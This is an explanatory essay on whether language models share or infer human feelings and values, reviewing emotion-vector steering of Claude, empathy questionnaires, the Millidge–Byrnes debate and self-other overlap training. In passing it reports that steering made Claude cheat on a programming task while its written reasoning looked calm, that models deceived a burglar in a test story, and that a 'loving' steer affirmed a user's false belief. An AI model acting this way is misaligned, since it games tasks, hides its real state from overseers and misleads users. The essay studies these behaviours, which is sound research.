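Steering shows how the separate record affects the model's replies. The researchers gave the model a user message containing only "Hi, Claude." When they added the vector for fear in the current speaker, the model replied that it didn't know what to do and needed help. When they instead added the vector for fear in the other speaker, it told the user "You're safe." It apologised when they added the vector for anger in the other speaker.

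The vector for another speaker's anger was most similar to the current speaker's vectors for feeling sorry, guilty and docile. For another speaker's fear, the closest vectors included "valiant" and "vigilant", as well as "trapped" and "afraid". Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that the last two may be a trace of emotional contagion. For another speaker's nervousness, the closest were "impatient", "grumpy" and "irritated". These similarities are modest, and since Claude wrote the dialogues, they may partly reflect its predictions of how people react. The current speaker's emotions look more like reactions to the other speaker's feeling than like the same feeling. Reassuring a frightened person resembles empathic concern more than affective empathy, and being irritated by a nervous person resembles neither.

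One small experiment comes closer to the mechanism simulation theorists propose. The researchers asked the model "How does he feel?" without saying who "he" was, and began its answer with "He feels". Adding the "guilty" vector made it describe someone ashamed, and adding "proud" made it describe someone standing tall with his hands on his hips. When they asked "How do you feel?", the same vectors made the matching emotion words more likely, though the model often added that it wasn't sure it felt anything. The same states therefore influence both what the model attributes to other people and how it describes itself.

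The man didn't exist, though, so no answer could be right or wrong. A state that changes what an observer attributes to others can easily make the observer less accurate, as thirst may have done to the gym-goers judging stranded hikers. Another steering experiment suggests how this could happen with values. A user said their paintings predicted disasters and they were now scared to paint them. Without steering, the model expressed doubt, suggested sealing up a dated painting as a test, and took the fear seriously. With the "loving" vector added, it called the paintings a gift and encouraged the user to keep going. Someone frightened by a false belief would presumably want, on reflection, to learn that it was false, so the more loving reply served the user's values worse.

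### Others first, then itself

Simulation theory assumes that people first have their own emotions and preferences and later use them to understand others. Claude developed in roughly the opposite order. It first learned to predict text by and about millions of people, and Anthropic later trained it to play one character, the assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues think the model mostly acquired its emotion vectors in the first stage and then applied them to the assistant as well as to everyone else. They point out that humans have a first-person perspective from birth, while the model began without one.

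Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor who has to get inside a character's head. This is close to Gordon's version of simulation theory. But a method actor usually draws on memories of real grief or fear, while the model has only what it learned from text.

The model's states also seem to change with the text. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but Claude's vectors mostly track whichever emotion matters for the next few words. The researchers looked for something more lasting by training a classifier to recognise a speaker's emotion even when the speaker was hiding it or talking about something else. When the speaker was hiding an emotion, the classifier identified it from 15 options 76% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing.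 On ordinary documents, however, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. Each dialogue also began with a description of the speaker's real emotion, so the 76% doesn't show that the model could have inferred the emotion without being told.

Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent emotional state, though their methods may have missed one. The model can also retrieve a character's emotion from earlier text when it becomes relevant, which may be enough for many judgements. But a doctor can feel uneasy for a week until she thinks of the garden, and a system whose states depend on the text in front of it may be less likely to return to something nobody has mentioned.

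### Decoding emotions in a smaller model

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, use "affective empathy" quite differently, to mean producing a response that suits the other person's emotional state. On this definition, a polite receptionist who feels nothing has affective empathy, but a son who shares his father's fear lacks it if he says the wrong thing.

The study used Llama-3.2-3B, a small model whose activations anyone can inspect, and 4,000 short descriptions of situations, each labelled with one of ten emotions. Researchers trained a simple classifier to name the emotion from the model's activations at each stage of processing. The best classifier was right 63.6% of the time on descriptions it hadn't seen. Guessing would score 10%, and a classifier that used only word counts from the descriptions scored 54.6%. Vocabulary alone was therefore enough for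 most of the accuracy, and the model's processing added nine percentage points. The processing didn't help distinguish "afraid" from "terrified", where word counts were slightly more accurate (61.4% against 60.3%).

The researchers also compared users' messages with the model's replies. In 77% of cases, the reply was less aligned with the user's emotion than the message was, and the drop was largest for angry and furious users. Replies to grateful users were slightly more aligned. If affective empathy means sharing a feeling, this is evidence against the model having it, at least for anger. But as Bollepally and colleagues note, a good reply to an angry person is often calm, and their instructions told the model to act as a medical assistant.

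The study can't show whether the model uses the emotion information that the classifier found, because the researchers didn't alter that information. The labels also came from people describing a whole situation, and the opening message didn't always reveal the emotion. One message labelled "furious" was "I spent 5 hours baking a cake yesterday." A reader could guess that something then happened to the cake, but might equally expect the writer to be proud.

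### Asking a model how much it feels

Several research teams have given language models questionnaires designed for people. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues in which GPT-4's answers showed the same division between cognitive and affective empathy as people's answers, but at a lower overall level. The answers from Llama 3, an open model, didn't show this division.

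*Heartificial Intelligence* tested eleven models with the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, a self-report measure of how often people share and respond to others' feelings. GPT-4o scored 14, compared with about 45 for psychology students and 41 for a group of adolescents with behaviour problems. Five of the models scored 0.

The zeros are suspicious. The questionnaire has 16 items scored from 0 to 4, and half are worded so that agreeing indicates less empathy. Under the standard scoring, answering "never" to everything would give 0 on eight items and 4 on the other eight, for a total of 32. To score 0, a model would have to give the least empathetic answer to every item. It seems more likely that the models refused to answer, or that the researchers added up the raw answers without reversing half of them. One of the five, TinyLlama, also scored close to chance on a test of understanding emotions,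 so it may not have understood the questions.

Even with perfect scoring, the answers would be weak evidence about the models' internal states. The researchers told the models to respond as if they were evaluating their own emotional experiences, in effect asking them to play a part. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves, and a model trained to deny having feelings will score low regardless of its internal states. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering with the "desperate" vector could make Claude cheat on a programming task while its written reasoning remained calm, so a model's words can fail to reveal a state that is affecting its behaviour.

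The pattern of strong cognitive and weak affective empathy also depends on the measure. In *Talk, Listen, Connect* (2024), people and GPT-4o rated how empathic various responses were. GPT-4o's ratings correlated moderately with people's for affective empathy (r = 0.35) and hardly at all for cognitive empathy (r = 0.019), the reverse of what one would expect from the questionnaires. This may be partly a statistical effect, since the human ratings varied only about half as much for cognitive empathy as for affective empathy, which makes a correlation harder to find. Rating responses is also a different skill, because a rater can recognise empathy in a response without having any.

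### Would an AI share feelings by default?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that shared feeling comes automatically with learning, at least in systems organised like a mammal's brain. If so, nobody would have to build it into them. According to *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (Millidge, 2023), an animal can't experience every situation in advance, so its brain learns to predict how rewarding a new one will be from those it has been in. It bases these predictions on its general picture of the world. An efficient picture represents "I am in pain" and "she is in pain" in similar ways, because it would be wasteful to store every concept twice, once for oneself and once for others. The prediction the animal learned for its own pain therefore also applies to hers, and her pain seems bad too.

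This would explain why people empathise more with those who resemble them, and more with mammals than with insects. It also suggests that an AI system might care about humans to some extent, without being specifically designed to, if it learned to predict rewards in this way and represented humans as similar to itself.

Steven Byrnes objected in a comment that the spillover wouldn't last. Suppose a child's brain predicts a reward whenever she sees somebody eating chocolate. When somebody else is eating it, no reward arrives, and her brain lowers the prediction. If each correction removed a tenth of the remaining prediction, only $0.9^{20} \approx 12\%$ would be left after twenty corrections. A learner that can tell eating chocolate from watching somebody else eat it, as any competent adult can, will soon value the two separately.

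Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, makes the same point using tofu and feta. They look alike and people pick up both with a fork, but liking tofu doesn't make anyone keep liking feta. Eating tofu and watching a friend eat it are at least as different as tofu and feta are. A small child might briefly confuse eating with watching, but experience would correct the mistake.

Adults have empathy, so Byrnes has to explain why learning doesn't remove it. He suspects that the brain has an evolved mechanism that detects when a thought is about someone else's feelings and withholds the correction. Millidge replied that people become less sensitive with experience, and that the brain may turn the spillover into shared happiness for a friend and gloating over an enemy. Both Byrnes and Millidge think that something beyond plain learning shapes adult empathy, and another commenter predicted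 that an AI without those evolved influences wouldn't develop it.

Millidge and Byrnes disagree about motivation but hardly at all about inference. Like Hubinger, Millidge thinks that a system can learn to model other minds just by learning to predict, and calls this ability "not really related to empathy at all". Byrnes accepts that people understand others by simulating them, and denies only that simulating others makes people care about them. A commenter on Byrnes's essay describes picturing an opponent's dismay after a sudden comeback in a strategy game and feeling delighted. The commenter doubts that a more accurate picture would change that feeling.

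Byrnes also explains that using one's own reactions is sensible when the reason for them applies in the other case. Someone who enjoys the feel of a fork sliding into tofu can expect to enjoy it with feta too, but someone who picks up tofu only because she likes the taste has learned nothing about feta. Similarly, if an observer hates sitting still for four hours because it is boring, and the man on dialysis gets bored too, her reaction is some evidence of how he finds it. If she hates it because of an old back injury, her reaction is no guide to his.

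### A different kind of observer

Another commenter on Byrnes's essay gave a simpler reason to expect shared feeling: simulating other people on one's own brain also produces some of their feelings. Like Armstrong's empathy module, this explanation relies on people being alike.

An AI system can't assume this likeness. One of Millidge's readers worried that people can empathise with pain because they have felt it, and that an AI would share no such "common currency" with them. The reader thought this would push the AI towards separate machinery for modelling humans and itself. The correction in the equation would then be enormous.

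An observer that used Claude's preferences as its starting point for inferring a person's values could begin far from them. Claude rated "have a conversation with no task or purpose" at 1387, well below "convert units and do basic arithmetic calculations" at 1723. But a man who spends twelve hours a week on dialysis may value a pointless chat with the next patient more than anything else in his day.

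A language model doesn't have to start from the preferences that its developers gave the assistant, however. It can instead use what it has learned about the people in its training text, including lonely old men. Millidge makes the related point that an AI trained on human text may come to represent people's experiences as close to its own. If so, the model would get from text the likeness to other people that humans get from biology, but with gaps where the text has little about bodies or about people who seldom write.

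### Building it in

Some researchers have tried to design shared states. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* uses active inference, a theory in which agents choose actions by predicting what they will observe and comparing it with what they prefer. Its agents also predict what their partner will observe and give some weight to the partner's preferences. They played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agents cooperated when both had this form of empathy. The game's rules specify the payoffs, so the agents did not have to discover what their partner valued.

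*Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* trained small neural networks on a game about a frog and a toad, and looked for neurons that responded in the same way to the network's own character and to the other character. Such neurons appeared under some conditions, and the paper links them to cooperative behaviour. It doesn't test whether networks with more of these neurons are better at working out what an unfamiliar partner wants.

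Marc Carauleanu and colleagues, who include Berg, tried to bring self and other together directly in language models. For their 2024 paper *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, they wrote pairs of sentences that differed mainly in whether they were about the model or someone else, and trained the model to reduce

$$\lVert h_{\text{self}} - h_{\text{other}} \rVert^2$$

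which measures how far apart its activations are for the two sentences. They then tested it with a story in which a burglar called Bob wants the most valuable item in the house and asks which room to go to. Before the training, a model with 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, misled him 73.6% of the time, and afterwards 17.2%. Two larger models, which had always misled him, did so less than 10% of the time.

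This result is about honesty. The model can read what Bob wants in the story, so it doesn't have to infer it. Too much overlap could even make inference worse, because a model that no longer distinguished its own preferences from a patient's would project its own onto the patient, as surrogates sometimes do.

### An experiment on value inference

None of these studies tests whether shared evaluative states help an AI to infer values. A direct test would be to disable those states and see whether the system's judgements got worse. Zhu and colleagues, cited by Sofroniew and colleagues, did something similar for beliefs. They found where a language model represents what characters believe, and showed that altering those representations changed the model's scores on tests of mindreading.

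To test inferences about values, researchers would need cases that the model couldn't solve by reproducing what people usually write. They could interview patients at length about their lives, then ask each about an invented treatment with an unfamiliar side effect, giving them the facts and a few weeks to think. They would give the model each interview, without any remark that revealed the patient's feelings about the treatment, and have it predict the patient's considered answer. Its score would be how much more accurate it was than a guess based on what most patients said.

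They would then run the test again with the emotion vectors removed. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular directions of length one that together span those vectors, the model's activations $h$ become

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

so that nothing remains along any of them. As a comparison, the researchers would remove the same number of randomly chosen directions, because almost any damage might make the model somewhat worse.

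Removing the "afraid" vector might also remove the model's concept of fear. The model would then do badly because it lacked that concept, which a theory-theorist would also predict. The researchers need a model like the Huntington's patients, who seem to have lost much of their disgust but still knew what disgusts people.

Anthropic found that the vectors predicted Claude's preferences about equally well at every stage of processing, but steering changed those preferences strongly only in the middle stages. So researchers could block the vectors only in those stages. They would first check that the model's own preferences had become less pronounced and that it could still explain fear and recognise it in a story. If its predictions about the patients then worsened more than they did after random damage, the evaluative states would have been contributing something beyond the concepts alone.

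A second version would change the model's evaluations instead of removing them. If making the model averse to gardening also made it predict that a devoted gardener would give up his garden more easily, the model would be using its own evaluations to infer his. Simulation theorists describe this kind of reuse, and here it would cause an error.

If blocking the states didn't affect the model's accuracy, the model would be inferring people's values some other way. That would be evidence against the claim that accurate inference requires even functional affect, provided the model was good at judging unusual patients to begin with. A large drop in accuracy would show only that this model relies on such states, since another model could have learned to infer values without them.
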